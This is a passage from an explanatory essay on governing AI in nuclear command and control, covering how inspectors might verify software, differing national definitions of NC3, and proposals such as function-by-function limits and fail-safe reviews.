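Satellites can photograph missile silos, which take a long time to build, but not software, which a state can replace in minutes. If the United States built the proposed "dead hand", inspectors who found it in manual mode one day could not be certain it would still be in that mode the next.

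Cryptography offers a partial solution. A state could give inspectors a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint, so inspectors could return a year later and confirm that a machine still held the same program, without reading it. But they would have to trust that the machine they were shown was the one in use. They also couldn't learn from the fingerprint what the program does, or whether a second computer in another bunker runs a different one.

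Inspectors would also have to check officers' standing orders. A photograph of an officer at a console is very weak evidence of human oversight if those orders require the officer to approve every warning above 95% confidence.

States don't agree on what they would be checking. In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found no shared definition of human control. The meaning of "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) also varies. In China it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision-making. If both countries promised to keep AI out of NC3, they might be promising different things.

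Promises that cannot be verified still have some value, because they give officers and officials a reason to object if their own government starts to build something that would break one. But they are a poor basis for trust between rivals, and a state that fears a surprise attack would be unwise to rely on them.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Recent proposals mostly try to turn the general principle of human control into specific requirements. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that would put that principle into practice.

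Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states use bilateral or multilateral talks to identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising. States could also work out what human oversight means for each nuclear function, instead of for "nuclear weapons" as a whole. Principles of accountability, safety and reliability testing would need technical standards and oversight mechanisms to support them. Su and colleagues favour starting with modest goals that states could reach soon, and using existing forums such as the international summits on responsible military AI.

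Setting limits function by function is a good idea because it would expose the gap in most current promises. Two governments might agree, for example, that no learned model may validate a launch order, and that a fused warning picture must always come with the separate sensor readings. But a government would have to reveal something about its command system to negotiate such a list, and secrecy about that system helps protect its forces. Su and colleagues also recognise that the hope of an advantage, or the fear of falling behind, may push states towards more AI. A state that thinks AI will help it survive a first strike has little reason to accept limits if it can't verify that the other side is following them.

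Modest goals also have a drawback, because governments may find it easy to sign another statement about human control over the launch decision and then treat the subject as settled.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants each nuclear-armed state to conduct *fail-safe reviews* of its own systems. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks for ways in which nuclear weapons could be used by accident, through misjudgement or without authority. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, which the Initiative published in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that these reviews must now take account of AI. Past reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that human judgement was central and that engineers could test the technology adequately. Williams thinks all three assumptions may no longer hold.

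The proposal has two advantages over a treaty. A state can act without waiting for a rival or letting in foreign inspectors, and the review can cover AI wherever it is used, including in intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Reviewers might find that a chatbot had helped write an assessment used in nuclear planning, which neither section 1638 nor the Air Force manual would require anyone to check for.

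A review would still be difficult to do well. Williams writes that the people who build the leading models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise and very high security clearances. It would also have to keep up with updates to the models. If a state held a review every five years and updated a model every three months, 20 versions would go into service between reviews. A review could require new tests after each update, as the Air Force does for critical software.

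The reviewers would also lack independence, because they would work for the government whose systems they were examining. Most of their findings would be secret, so the public and other states would have to trust that the government had fixed the problems they found. Such a review arguably would not reassure an adversary, but it could prevent an accident, which would benefit the adversary too.

A government could also, without any international agreement, extend the Air Force's methods to systems that provide warning and advice. Independent testers would keep their tests secret from developers, treat fusion software as critical and certify every new version.

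The Air Force manual is hard to apply to warning systems, mainly because it relies on having a safe state to fall back on. If weapon software detects a serious fault, it stops all critical signals, and the weapon does nothing. The manual treats a failure to launch as a reliability problem, and generally not as a safety problem. A warning system has no such safe state, because shutting down could mean missing a real attack. Designers could make it pass the raw sensor readings to people when it fails, but those people would then have only the remaining minutes to decide for themselves whether an attack was real.
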